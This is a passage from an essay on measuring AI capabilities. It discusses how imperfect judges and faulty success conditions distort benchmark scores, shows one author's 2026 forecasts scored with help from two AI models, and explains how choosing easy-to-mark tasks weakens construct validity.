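If the judge accepted 77 per cent of successes (t = 0.77) and 23 per cent of failures (f = 0.23), its balanced accuracy would be the same, but a system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 72 per cent of the time. A system that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would appear to succeed 28 per cent of the time, and most of its recorded successes would be false. Even a flawless system would have only a 7 per cent chance of ten accepted attempts in a row, so the requirement of 59 is meaningless with a judge like this.

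If a judge passes a fraction t of successful attempts and a fraction f of failed ones, an examiner who knows t and f can calculate the true success rate s from the measured pass rate m, using s = (m − f) / (t − f). People have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand to estimate t and f, and both values may change when the system or the task does. For the device test, a hygrometer is a better judge than a program that looks at pictures. But Li, Luo and colleagues cite a review of about 150 ways of checking robots, in which there was a trade-off between the availability of a judgement and its credibility.

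The success condition may be wrong as well. In an analysis of failed attempts from OpenRUA, another robotics project, about a quarter involved a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it. A robot told to put a moka pot on the stove might fail because the condition also required the handle to point left. If a system fails 40 of 100 tasks and ten of those failures involve such a condition, its correct score could be as high as 70 instead of 60. It could also be below 60, because an analysis of failures leaves out attempts that a faulty condition wrongly accepted.

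The scoring in *Hurtling through 2026* shows how these problems affect open-ended tasks in general. In January 2026 the author made ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do that year, pairing easier tasks, each given an 80 per cent chance, with harder ones given 20 per cent. In August the author scored the forecasts with help from two models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol.

| Field | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
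|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that resembles a festival entry | Not done |
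| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make a game as good as certain favourites | Clearly not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The Olympiad has official marks, and several systems got all 42, so nobody had to argue about that forecast. The birthday party was much harder to score. Fable rated it likely that an AI had organised one without anyone documenting it, while Sol rated this unlikely. The author leaned towards Sol's view but called the result unclear, because an agent might manage a party if someone spent more on it than the party was worth. A panel applying the feasibility rule in Marcus and Brundage's bet would face the same problem.

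For the video task, Fable at first accepted that AI had succeeded, but when the author asked for the best examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. The mathematics paper was hard to score because of how the task was worded. AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The author had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the forecast beaten in spirit, though a stricter judge could have ruled the other way on the same evidence.

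### Tasks that are easy to mark

Examiners can avoid many of these errors by choosing tasks that a program can mark reliably, but that choice affects the result. Naam argues that benchmarks with mechanical scoring favour clearly defined tasks over messy real work, even in programming. Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that it chose its ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them disproportionately easy for AI.

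The reliability required may greatly affect the measured result. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* considers software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It forecasts that AI will reach a 50 per cent time horizon of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026, but a horizon closer to hours or days at 90 per cent reliability.

Choosing tasks because they are easy to mark can weaken a test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is said to measure. Even with exact rules, hidden tasks and accurate judges, a test can measure the wrong thing. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) makes this criticism of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations. Hundreds of experts worked on it, probably at a cost of millions of dollars, yet Epoch considers even this careful benchmark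 a flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. In a keynote talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the head of a Princeton team that evaluates agents similarly complains that the public tends to take rising benchmark scores to mean that agents will soon replace workers, although deployment depends on other factors too.

An examiner can check construct validity by seeing whether the scores predict performance on other tasks that should depend on the same ability. If the device test measures practical understanding, systems that do well on it should also be better at finding the fault in a broken device. The ranking of the systems should also stay roughly the same when another examiner chooses new devices and recruits new judges. If the ranking changes completely, the scores mostly reflect the examiner's choices. This comparison would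 require several systems and at least two full versions of the test, and nobody appears to have published even one full version.
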